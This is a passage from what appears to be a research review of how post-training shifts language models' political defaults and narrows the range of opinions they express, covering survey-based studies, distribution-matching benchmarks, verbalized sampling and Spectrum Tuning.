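A model that picks one option on a survey may not argue for it in conversation. Röttger and colleagues (2024) raised this objection using the Political Compass Test. According to Faulborn and colleagues' summary of that work, the answers change substantially when a statement is introduced in different words or when the model must choose from a list instead of replying freely. The format could matter because developers encourage feedback-trained models to avoid taking a stance on contentious issues, yet some of these models refused to answer OpinionQA's multiple-choice questions only 1 to 2 percent of the time. Santurkar and colleagues found the same broad trends in OpinionQA when they reordered the options or added instructions, but they left open whether their results would carry over to free conversation.

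Faulborn and colleagues designed their study to meet this objection. They wrote each statement in three versions (the original, a paraphrase and a political opposite) and combined each version with ten introductions, one of which was blank. Only one introduction asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and the others let the model answer in free text. Running every combination three times on 11 models produced 88,110 answers. A classifier then labelled each answer as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

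For left-wing statements, they take the share a model agrees with and subtract the share it disagrees with. They do the same for right-wing statements and combine the results:

bias = (right-wing score − left-wing score) / 2

Suppose a model agrees with 70 percent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 percent, for a score of 0.5. It agrees with 30 percent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60 percent, for a score of −0.3. Its bias is (−0.3 − 0.5)/2 = −0.4, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

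The post-trained models still leaned further left than the base models across the different introductions, so the shift is not just a product of forced choice. Its size is less certain, because asking for a rating moved the scores far more than rewording an open question did, and in no consistent direction. GPT-3.5 also looked more left-wing on the Political Compass Test than on the academic survey. Small differences in framing can produce answers that count toward opposite political sides. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that people who can work but refuse to should not expect society's support, and also that government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, though many people hold both views.

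Aldahoul and colleagues tested variations of their prompt, which told models to pretend to be a US voter. Without that instruction, the models' answers agreed fairly well with the originals (kappa of about 0.7). When asked to answer "as an LLM", several models refused to take a position, but kappa stayed above 0.6 for those that still answered most questions.

The base models pose a more serious problem, because a score near the centre can have different causes. On Faulborn and colleagues' measure, a model that agrees with everything scores zero, since its agreement with the left cancels its agreement with the right, and a model that answers at random also scores about zero. The base version of Llama 2 7B leaned moderately left when the introduction asked for its opinion and strongly right when the introduction said "please respond". Faulborn and colleagues warn that the base models' estimates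 are very uncertain because many of their answers were poor. The study kept only answers that the classifier could label with high confidence, which removed about a third of the data overall.

Forced choice doesn't solve this problem either. Aldahoul and colleagues had to drop a fourth model family, Mistral Nemo, because its base model chose whichever option came first on every question. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), the base version of OLMo, an open research model, answered "no" to all 1,222 questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model stayed close to even odds, giving "yes" an average probability of 55 percent, plus or minus 9 points. Its post-trained version averaged 50 percent, plus or minus 41 points, because it gave strong answers in both directions.

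Checking both answer orders would catch a model like Mistral Nemo but not one like OLMo, which answers "no" in either order. Some of the measured shift may therefore come from post-trained models taking a definite position where the base model had none. This would fit Aldahoul and colleagues' finding that the base models they tested gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the post-trained versions were about as consistent as strong partisans. The evidence that post-trained models lean left by default is thus stronger than the evidence that base models start in the political centre.

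### Annotators, guidelines and training data

The groups whose opinions OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched best resemble the people who supplied the feedback. InstructGPT's labelers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were 65 or older. Santurkar and colleagues note the similarity but caution that OpenAI's production systems may have used different workers and data. Age is weaker evidence that the labelers shaped the models' opinions, because every model represented people over 65 poorly, including base models that these workers had no part in training.

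The three model families in Aldahoul and colleagues' study came from Alibaba in China, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and Meta in the United States, yet the post-trained models ended up expressing similar opinions. A single pool of annotators could not explain this result. The developers may have used overlapping public datasets or given similar instructions to different annotators.

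Annotators' answers may also be poor evidence of what they prefer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, compare annotation to survey research, where people often answer questions they have no opinion on, form a preference on the spot or read the same question in different ways. In two RLHF datasets, they removed the annotators whose answers were most inconsistent. This reversed the majority's judgment about whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 percent of cases and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was skewed in one direction, so hiring more annotators of the same kind would not average it out. Because the annotators were judging harm, these results don't show whether similar errors push a model's politics left or right.

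Developers shape the answers before any annotator sees a prompt. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists some of their decisions, such as who qualifies as an annotator, which values the instructions mention, whether to check answers against the designers' own labels and whether to average out disagreement. If a developer drops annotators who often disagree with its own labels, the remaining judgments will reflect the developer's views more closely. The paper finds that technical reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all. Written guidelines could plausibly have caused the rise in neutral answers, and *Whose Side Are You On?* suggests that developers were trying to make their models more neutral. Guidelines would explain a leftward shift only if they also favoured left-leaning answers, whether deliberately or not.

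A reward model could add its own political lean when it generalises from the annotators' choices to new questions. Researchers could test this directly by comparing its scores for pairs of left- and right-wing answers that are equally well written. Surveys of released models can't separate this effect from the influence of the annotators or the guidelines, because they measure only the final model.

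*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified documents in several open datasets by political leaning. In one instruction-tuning dataset, 2.27 percent of documents leaned left and 0.36 percent leaned right, a ratio of about 6 to 1. The ratio was about 4.5 to 1 in a DPO dataset and lower in two pre-training datasets, at about 2.5 to 1 in the Pile and 2.3 to 1 in RefinedWeb.

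Most base models in the matched comparisons did not lean clearly left, as they should have if the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents alone decided a model's default. The greater imbalance in post-training data could explain the difference between base and post-trained models. A base model may also learn the left-leaning text as one voice among many, with post-training then making a similar voice the default.

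*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared OLMo's positions on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the stances in its instruction-tuning and preference data and found no significant correlation. This is weak evidence against a link, because the instruction data had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases and the preference data for only 10. The general tone of the training examples may also matter more than political documents, and a search for individual court cases would miss its effect.

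Fine-tuning data can change a model's political lean. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, further training on economic data coded as right-wing cut GPT-4.1's lean toward Democrats from 0.047 to 0.008, and a variant of that training cut it to −0.002. The examples were deliberately slanted, so the result doesn't show that ordinary instruction data caused the original lean.

### Socially approved answers

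Another explanation, which does not require anyone to prefer left-wing politics, is that annotators reward answers they approve of, and these may differ from what people actually think or do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this idea in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* by asking 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families to predict 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games. In one game, a seller who knows a product's quality recommends it to a buyer in each of 20 rounds, and the buyer gradually learns how far to trust the seller.

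Before each human decision, the researchers gave each model the rules and the history so far, then recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. The base model's probabilities correlated better with the real decisions in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's in 22. Prompt format does not explain this result, because base models still came out ahead by about 5 to 1 when both models received the same plain text, and by a similar margin when both received the post-trained model's chat format.

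The result reversed when there was no history to learn from. Post-trained models won by 4.1 to 1 on games played only once and by 2.2 to 1 on choices between lotteries, and they also did better in the first round of the longer games. In the one-shot games, their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only their own. People's choices in these games also correlate with the equilibrium (0.62), so a model that leans toward it predicts them fairly well. Over repeated rounds, people retaliate and return favours, and the equilibrium becomes a poorer guide to their choices. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training shifts a model's predictions from what people do toward what they endorse.

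Their study suggests how a political lean could arise without partisan annotators, though it measured predictions of behaviour and so can't show that the same shift causes political defaults. If annotators prefer answers that sound fair and considerate, training may favour "support" on questions about helping people with healthcare or welfare, which counts as a left-wing answer. Aldahoul and colleagues' survey fits this account, since it found a strong lean on these issues and a weaker one on taxes and gun control. But annotators with liberal views might produce a similar pattern.

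Research on discrimination gives this explanation some support. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that post-trained models often show less bias when a prompt states a person's race or gender, while biases can persist when the cues are indirect. One study it cites found little open prejudice when the prompt mentioned race explicitly, but substantial bias when the text was written in African American English, especially in models trained with human feedback. This is what one would expect if training had taught the models which answers are acceptable without changing their other associations. However, in another study covered by the review, instruction-tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants but disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, and both effects were much weaker in the base models. A general preference for socially approved answers would explain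 why the models favoured female and Black applicants, but not why they disadvantaged applicants with disabilities.

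## How far post-training narrows the spread of opinions

Models with the same default stance can differ in how often they express other views. In OpinionQA, text-davinci-003 typically put over 99 percent of its probability on one option. This was an early sign that post-training reduces variety, but the study had no matching base model for comparison. Grief-Albert and colleagues had matching base models for three open models, Qwen3-14B, Olmo-3-7B and Olmo-3-32B.

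### Sampled answers to economic questions

The study used 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. Each model answered under seven conditions, one with no group named and six in which it answered as a Democrat, a Republican, someone very liberal, someone very conservative, a Protestant or a person with a high income. For emulation, the model wrote 100 free-text answers to each question without seeing the options, and a judge model sorted them. For estimation, the model saw the options and stated the percentages directly.

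Two choices in the setup made the post-trained models more likely to vary their answers. The researchers raised these models' sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes less probable tokens more likely to appear. In the condition without a group, they also instructed the models to "reflect the full range of American opinion".

The table gives the average distance from the human answers over the seven conditions, so lower is better.

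| Model | Emulation, total variation | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, total variation | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
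| Olmo 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Equal shares | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

In emulation, every post-trained model did worse than its base model in all seven conditions, on both measures. On total variation distance, the post-trained models also did worse than giving every option an equal share, in all 21 combinations of model and condition. The largest error came from the post-trained Qwen model answering as someone very conservative. Its distance was 0.597, so about 60 percent of its answers would have to move to another option to match the real respondents. The base Qwen model's distance was 0.284.

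The answers also became more similar in wording. Grief-Albert and colleagues compared the first 25 words of any two answers to the same question and measured how many two-word sequences they shared. The overlap was 8 to 14 times greater in the post-trained models than in the base models, partly because the base models' answers overlapped by only 1.4 to 2 percent. For single words, the overlap was about three to five times greater. Two answers can share their wording and still disagree, so the distances in the table are better evidence about opinions.

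Post-training, however, widened the differences between groups. For each pair of the six groups, the researchers compared the distance between the model's two sets of answers with the distance between the two groups of people. Groups differed about 70 percent as much as they do in reality in the base models, and about twice as much in the post-trained models.

A narrow spread within each group can produce this exaggeration. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans choose a given answer, a gap of 20 points. A model that always gives the majority answer for the group it is playing widens the gap to 100 points. The post-trained models were also less accurate about which groups disagree most. The rank correlation between their group distances and the human ones was 0.35 to 0.59, compared with 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models.

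### Whether the base models' spread is real opinion

A model can also produce a wide spread of answers by answering at random. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models on 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey, measuring the probability each model gave to each option letter. How evenly the base models spread their answers hardly depended on the question. They split about as evenly on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer "no", as on the respondent's sex, on which people split almost in half.

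All the models favoured the option labelled "A" to some degree, and the smaller ones often chose little else. To remove this bias, the researchers averaged the results over every possible order of the options, or a large sample of orders. Every base model then chose each option about equally often on almost every question.

This suggests a simpler reason why base models in OpinionQA seemed closest to moderates, people with lower incomes, Protestants and Roman Catholics. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, these groups' answers are the most evenly spread across the options, so any model that spreads its answers evenly will resemble them. People over 65, whom every model represented poorly, are the age group whose answers are least evenly spread. They suggest that the shift toward liberal and wealthy groups after feedback training could be a similar artefact. This explanation is harder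 to accept for the leftward shift in general, since Faulborn and colleagues also found it in free-text answers, which have no option order.

However, averaging over option orders gives a model that always picks "A" an exactly equal share for each answer, whatever it would have written in its own words. The result therefore shows that option letters reveal very little about these base models' opinions, but their free text might reveal more.

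The instruction-tuned models' answers depended more on the question but were not consistently closer to the census. Even GPT-4, which came closest, gave answers nearer to the census than to an even split among the answer options on only 6 of the 25 questions. Some of the spread that post-training removes is presumably this kind of noise.

Grief-Albert and colleagues avoided the problem with letters by collecting free text, yet their base models beat equal shares on total variation distance in only 11 of 21 comparisons. All three models did so when answering as Democrats and as very liberal people, but none did as Republicans or very conservative people. Equal shares fit the two left-wing groups badly (0.33 and 0.34, compared with about 0.25 for the others), while the base models' errors stayed between 0.22 and 0.30 for every group, so these results don't show that the models were much better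 at voicing the left.

The base models scored better on Wasserstein distance in 20 of the 21 comparisons. They often got the exact shares wrong but put their answers near the correct end of the scale. Chance explains only a small part of the remaining error. With 100 answers per question, a model that perfectly imitated an evenly divided public would still be off by about 0.07 by chance.

The group differences are the best evidence that the base models' spread contains real opinion, because answers unrelated to the group could not reproduce which groups disagree most. Noise could explain why those differences were too small. If 30 percent of a model's answers were unrelated to the group and the rest matched it perfectly, the differences between groups would shrink to 70 percent of their true size. But if those unrelated answers fell evenly across the options, the model's total variation distance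 would be only about 0.08, while the base models' was around 0.26, so the base models must also get the shares wrong in other ways. Their usable answers look like a mixture of real group opinion and a good deal of error, even after the judge discarded between 13 and 21 percent of what they wrote as unusable.

### Questions on which people agree or disagree

Narrow answers do little harm when people mostly agree. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested how the effect of instruction tuning changes with the amount of human disagreement. They combined 20 datasets of human answers, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and risky choices, with participants from more than 130 countries. For each question, the model had to predict how a described population had answered. Its score was

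100 × (1 − model's distance from people / average distance of equal shares from people)

where the distance is total variation and the average runs over the dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100, equal shares average 0, and anything worse is negative. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

The researchers compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They measured disagreement among people by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly. On questions with near-consensus, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain fell almost linearly as disagreement grew (r = −0.942), reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and turned negative beyond that. On a two-option question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24. For the job question, tuning would therefore make little difference if people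 were divided 75 to 25 and would tend to lower the score if they were divided 60 to 40.

Two features of the design make this less decisive than the correlation suggests. One is that a base model with no information at all could produce the same pattern. Suppose equal shares are on average 0.25 away from the people in a dataset, the base model always answers evenly, and the tuned model always states 80–20:

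| How people split | Base score | Tuned score | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | −80 | 40 | +120 |
| 50–50 | 100 | −20 | −120 |

Tuning seems to help on the first question and hurt on the second, although the hypothetical base model simply gives each answer an equal share. Real base models did somewhat better. The best, OLMo-2-32B, scored 15.9 overall, which means its answers closed about a sixth of the gap between equal shares and the human answers.

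The two kinds of model also answered in different ways, which complicates the comparison. Hu and colleagues took the base models' answers from the probabilities of the option letters but asked the tuned models to state percentages, because tuned models scored consistently better that way. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' terms, the tuned models were estimating. If they had answered as respondents, they would probably have fallen behind the base models at a lower level of disagreement.

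Hu and colleagues also estimated that narrowing the answers lowered the score by 1.74 points, while the other effects of tuning raised it by 6.46. They attribute that gain mostly to better instruction following, though some of it may come from stating percentages. Tuning therefore helped on average, but the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo models predicted people's answers better before tuning. The tuned 7B version scored −21.4, far worse than assigning every answer an equal share.

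Fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow the spread of opinions. The Centaur models are Llama models fine-tuned on a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. On SimBench, a Centaur model improved on Llama 3.1 70B and kept that model's ability to match divided populations. Its overall score was only 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, which did better where people agreed. This is consistent with cross-entropy loss preserving a split that is present in the training data.

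### Variety between simulated individuals

Comparing two models that both follow instructions avoids much of the noise that base models introduce. Murthy, Ullman and Hu mostly did this in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2024), comparing instruction-tuned models with preference-tuned models from the same families, all with 7 billion parameters. They tested whether the simulated people in a population hold different concepts or all share the same one.

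In the first task, 150 simulated people each named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and did this twice per word. Answers should differ more between people than within one person if people have different ideas of a word's colour, but not if they all share the same vague idea. The gap between these two differences averages 15.82 for real people, on a scale of perceived colour difference, and no model came near that.

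The second task used questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A clustering method estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each animal or politician. For real people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for US politicians. For most models it was far lower, and they generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals.

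Preference training lowered the colour measure by 0.495 and the probability of multiple concepts by 0.079. Both effects were statistically significant, but the drop in the colour measure is only about 3 percent of the human score, so most of the shortfall relative to humans existed before preference training. In some conditions, however, the Gemma models showed at least as much variety after preference training as before.

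The study provides little evidence about base models. The only one it included, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that Murthy and colleagues left it out of the results for both tasks. In the remaining pairs, the preferences used for training came from AI systems, not people. The tasks also concerned colours and animals, which are not closely related to values.

Simulated people can disagree often without holding distinct points of view. On the similarity questions, two simulated people disagreed at least as often as two real people do, but their disagreements did not form clusters that would indicate different concepts. Putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question also increased diversity more than giving the model a persona did.

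### Distributions that models can state but do not sample

When the post-trained Olmo 32B model answered as a respondent, its answers were 0.427 away from the public's. When it estimated the percentage of people giving each answer, the distance fell to 0.185, which was also lower than the 0.274 for the base model's sampled answers. Qwen shows the same pattern. In these two models, information about how people disagree remained after post-training, even though their answers as respondents did not show it. The exception is the smallest pair, where the post-trained Olmo 7B model's estimates were slightly worse on total variation distance than giving every answer an equal share. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model that the researchers tested only on estimation, was the most accurate, at 0.142.

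However, a model could state a distribution accurately because it learned the percentages from published poll results, and still be unable to speak convincingly for the people polled. The Pew survey dates from 2019 and the models' training text runs to 2024 or 2025, so they may have seen reports of it. In most conditions, the base models' estimates were also more accurate than giving every answer an equal share, which indicates that the models had much of this knowledge before post-training.

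Zhang and colleagues' verbalized sampling tries to turn this knowledge back into varied answers by asking the model for several answers with their probabilities. The prompt can ask for answers from the whole distribution or only from its less likely parts. Their explanation is that a narrow model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. When asked for one answer, it gives the most typical answer, but when asked for a distribution, it gives the most typical distribution, which may resemble the one learned in pre-training.

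In one test, models asked to name a US state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. But when asked for a probability distribution over the states, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public pre-training corpus (a KL divergence of 0.12).

One test measured how much variety the method recovers in Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from each stage of training. The task was to continue a poem, and diversity was 100 percent minus the average similarity in meaning between continuations. The base model scored 45.4 percent. With a direct prompt, diversity fell to 20.8 percent after instruction tuning and 10.8 percent after DPO, less than a quarter of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 percent, two thirds of the base model's score. The trained model could therefore still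 produce most of the variety that was missing with the direct prompt. The remaining third of the base model's diversity may be lost, or this prompt may fail to bring it out.

In verbalized sampling, asking for probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers. Human raters scored the diversity of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4. For jokes, a direct prompt scored 1.83, a plain request for a list 2.93, and verbalized sampling 3.01, so the list accounted for nearly all the gain. For poems, the probabilities made more of a difference (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers on simple questions that have many correct answers. With GPT-4o, after 100 answers, the plain request had covered 92.8 percent of the correct answers and verbalized sampling 87.2 percent. With an 8-billion-parameter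 Llama model, the two did about equally well.

Zhang and colleagues' main experiments did not include an opinion survey. The closest was a simulation of 200 real conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. The model played the person being persuaded, produced several candidate replies at each turn, and continued with one of them. This brought the distribution of donations closer to that of real people than direct prompting did. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model fine-tuned on the real conversations.

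This makes verbalized sampling a promising way to get minority answers to contested questions from a post-trained model. It is less clear that those answers would appear in the right proportions, because the model's stated probabilities would have to match the share of people who hold each opinion, which is the estimation problem again. Matching a pre-training corpus isn't enough, because how often an opinion appears in text isn't proportional to how many people hold it.

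### Several views in one answer

Alternatively, a single answer from the post-trained model may cover views that the base model spread across several answers. Asked five times whether something is true, a base model might say "yes" three times and "no" twice, while the post-trained model gives five nearly identical answers that each explain both sides. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that this shift accounts for much of the apparent loss of diversity.

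One study compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 434 controversial questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and sampled five answers per question from each model. GPT-4 classified every answer as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took a side. The chat model gave far more "both" answers and was much more consistent from one sample to the next, with a word overlap between answers of 0.36 compared with the base model's 0.17. Its answers were also 11 times as long.

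Part of this change doesn't require training. With three examples of assistant-style replies in its prompt, the base model gave answers that were over five times as long, more consistent in stance and somewhat more alike in wording (0.23). Some of the narrowing therefore seems to come from answering as an assistant.

Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. GPT-4 rated the base model's answers to 50 open-ended requests, many of them for advice or suggestions, on how helpful they were and how much of their content the chat model's answer covered. The base answers with the most material missing from the chat answer tended to be the least helpful, and the chat answer mostly covered what the helpful ones said. They conclude that post-training removes irrelevant text and combines the rest.

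This is convincing for requests such as advice on managing time, where suggestions can be combined, but it is weaker evidence about values. GPT-4 is a post-trained model and may rate an opinion as unhelpful because it is one-sided. If so, the test would not count the suppression of that opinion as a loss. Aggregation also can't explain Grief-Albert and colleagues' results, because they prompted the models for a single participant's answer and the post-trained models' answers still fell too heavily on a few options.

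If post-trained models do gather the range of views into each answer, they should perform well on Overton pluralism. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with a representative US sample of 1,208 people. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains models to do better on this benchmark, describes the scoring. For each question, participants are grouped into clusters by opinion, and they rate from 1 to 5 how well a response represents their own view. The benchmark averages the ratings within each cluster and, in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' published results, applies a threshold of 4 to those averages. The score measures how many clusters the response covers, with a maximum of 1.

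The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41, and DeepSeek V3 scored highest. By this standard, a typical response left well over half of the range of opinion without good representation. The threshold is demanding, since a response that describes someone's view accurately but briefly might still earn only a 3. A low score can therefore mean either that a view is missing or that its holders thought the response covered it too briefly.

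These results are compatible with Lake and colleagues' findings, because a chat model's answer can include everything useful in five answers from a small base model and still fail to represent many of the people who hold opinions on the question. The benchmark scores don't measure the effect of post-training. Measuring that effect would require running the same test on matched base models.

Balance also differs from coverage. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation between a model's score and its political neutrality. An answer labelled "both" may give two standard positions and leave out a third, or take a cautious middle position that few people hold. An average score can hide such gaps, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking separately whether responses include the rarer positions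 that people support.

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) breaks real people's replies to a question into separate claims and counts how many of those claims a model's answer includes. The models' answers included fewer claims when the prompt revealed what the user believed.

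## Personas and examples given to base and post-trained models

A narrow default would matter less if a sentence or two about the user could change the model's answer. Suppose a researcher tells a model to answer the job question as a woman of 70, and the share of "stay" rises from 60 to 80 percent. If only 65 percent of women that age would say "stay", the answer has moved too far. The same model might also never drop below 55 percent "stay" for any persona, so it could not match a group in which fewer people would stay. Whether answers move, how accurate they are and how wide a range they cover are separate properties, and post-training can look helpful in a study of one and harmful in a study of another.

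### Predicting a person's next answer

To test accuracy, Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Few of the tasks have a single correct answer. Many contain one person's answers to a series of questions, such as survey responses, votes in an online town hall or film ratings. Others contain interchangeable items, such as haiku, or random draws from a known distribution. The model reads a description of the task and some pairs of inputs (such as a survey question) and outputs (the person's answer), then predicts the next output. For example, if someone has opposed three tax rises in a row, an accurate model should predict that they will oppose the fourth.

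The study compared the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with their developers' chat versions. It calls the chat versions "instruction-tuned", but its results reflect all of their post-training. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, accuracy fell significantly in 35 comparisons, rose significantly in 7 and did not change significantly in 33. (These counts add up to 75, but the paper gives the total as 76.) Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what chat models train on.

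The researchers repeated the procedure with eight ordinary benchmarks, including science questions, reading comprehension and the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy rose in 8 of 24 comparisons and fell in only 2. The chat models could therefore handle a prompt full of examples, but they may not have learned much from them, since a chat model can answer most science questions without any.

The scores for Spectrum Suite have a similar limitation. They average over prompts with different numbers of examples, so they measure how well a model predicts with examples, but not how much each example helps. A chat model could score lower because it ignores the examples, or because it starts with a worse guess about people but learns from the examples as quickly as the base model does. Comparing its accuracy after one example and after twenty would help to separate these explanations. Sorensen and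 colleagues leave the question to later work, but list three possible causes, which may act together: strong expectations from post-training that are hard to override with examples, too much training on tasks with one right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks.

### Why log loss fell further behind than accuracy

In one task, the model predicts a respondent's next answer on the World Values Survey, given between 1 and 21 of their earlier answers.

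| | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | Log loss, base | Log loss, chat | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.50 | 4.10 | 0.015 | 0.223 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 1.74 | 4.35 | 0.020 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.57 | 1.76 | 0.012 | 0.024 |

Accuracy depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. Log loss is the cross-entropy loss used in pre-training, computed here on the respondent's real answer, so it also depends on how much probability the model gave that answer. Gemma's accuracy fell by less than two points, but the geometric mean of the probability it gave the real answer fell from 22 percent to 1.7 percent.

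Two invented models show how this can happen. Both answer four-option questions with 40 percent accuracy. The cautious model gives its top answer a probability of 40 percent and each of the others 20 percent, for an average loss of 1.33. The confident model gives its top answer 99 percent and splits the remaining 1 percent evenly among the others. Its loss is almost zero when it is right and 5.7 when it is wrong, which averages 3.43.

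Calibration error measures this overconfidence. It groups predictions by the probability the model gave them and compares that probability with how often the predictions were right. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0, and the confident model above scores 0.59 on the answers it rates most likely. In the Gemma and Qwen chat models, the error was around 0.2, roughly ten or more times that of their base models.

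Llama's results show that overconfidence and misjudging people are different problems. Its loss rose the least of the three models, but its accuracy fell the most. Making the models less confident would reduce the excess loss in Gemma and Qwen, but it could not recover Llama's lost accuracy because it wouldn't change the answer each model rates most likely.

The pattern extends beyond this survey. On tasks with fixed answers, the Gemma and Qwen chat models had a higher loss than their base models in all 50 comparisons. For Llama, the chat model's loss was higher in 11 comparisons, about equal in 11 and lower in 3. On free-text tasks, the chat models did worse in 117 of 144 comparisons and better in 2. The free-text results are weaker evidence about opinions, because a chat model also has a high loss if it predicts polished prose and the respondent typed something short and untidy.

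Formatting probably doesn't explain these results, because each chat model received the prompt that suited it best. Gemma and Qwen received a chat prompt with detailed instructions about matching an uncertain process, while Llama received the same plain template as the base models.

### Training a model to follow examples

Spectrum Tuning, the remedy that Sorensen and colleagues propose, uses the same cross-entropy loss as ordinary instruction tuning but arranges the data differently:

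1. Start from a base model and choose a task, such as one respondent's answers to a survey.
2. Write the task's description at the top of the training text. One time in five, leave it out.
3. Shuffle the respondent's answers and add them one after another, each preceded by its question.
4. Compute the loss on the answers only. If there is no description, skip the first answer too, because the model has little to base a prediction on.
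5. Update the model, go on to the next task, and pass through the data only once.

For the first answer, the model has only the question and the description of the respondent. Its loss is lowest if its probabilities match the spread of answers among everyone who fits the description. By the tenth answer, it also has nine earlier answers from the same person, and its loss is lowest if it uses them to narrow its prediction. Training makes only one pass over the data, so the model has little chance to memorise respondents. In ordinary instruction tuning, by contrast, a prompt usually has one target response and no other samples from the same source.

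The researchers held back whole data sources for testing. The table shows averages over the three model families, and losses in the first column are scaled so that standard Spectrum Tuning equals 1.

| | Relative loss on fixed-answer tasks | Distance from target distribution | Distinct valid answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.19 | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Chat model | 2.62 | 0.228 | 11.7 |
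| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the chat model | 1.08 | 0.069 | 33.4 |

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. It is measured on seven datasets, most of which contain human answers. The last column comes from 22 simple tasks, such as naming a US state. In both cases, the prompt had a description but no examples. Base models did badly on the simple tasks because most of their outputs were invalid, and chat models did badly because they kept repeating themselves.

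Spectrum Tuning mostly restored calibration and variety, but overall it was no better than the base model at picking a person's most likely answer. Its accuracy matched the base model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, was higher in 3 and lower in 2. That is a modest result for training aimed at this skill, though base models were already hard to beat.

The bottom row is the most informative about how post-training works. When the same training started from the chat models' weights, it removed nearly all of the excess loss and brought the distributions as close to their targets as when it started from base models. So the chat models had not irreversibly lost the ability to spread their answers. However, the training used almost 39,000 sequences, so it may have taught the skill again rather than uncovered it.

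A smaller experiment offers evidence about what causes the narrowing. The researchers trained base models on 3,900 sequences from either ordinary benchmarks or Spectrum Suite, using the same format and loss. The distance from target distributions grew from 0.083 to 0.111 after training on the benchmarks, but stayed almost the same, at 0.086, after training on Spectrum Suite. Training on questions with one right answer can therefore make a model worse at matching a divided population, even without a reward model or preference data.

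Computing the loss on only the first answer in each sequence kept the distributions just as accurate (0.067), but the models then produced fewer distinct valid answers when given three examples and no description (33.0 out of 100 instead of 42.1). Training on the later answers seems to teach models to use examples.

The resulting models are poor assistants. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, Gemma scored 0.41 after Spectrum Tuning, while its chat version scored 0.81. Spectrum-tuned models also try to follow any description they receive, including a harmful one. Sorensen and colleagues say that diversity and good chat performance may conflict so much that developers need a separate model for each. They tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

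### How much one fact about a person moves the answer

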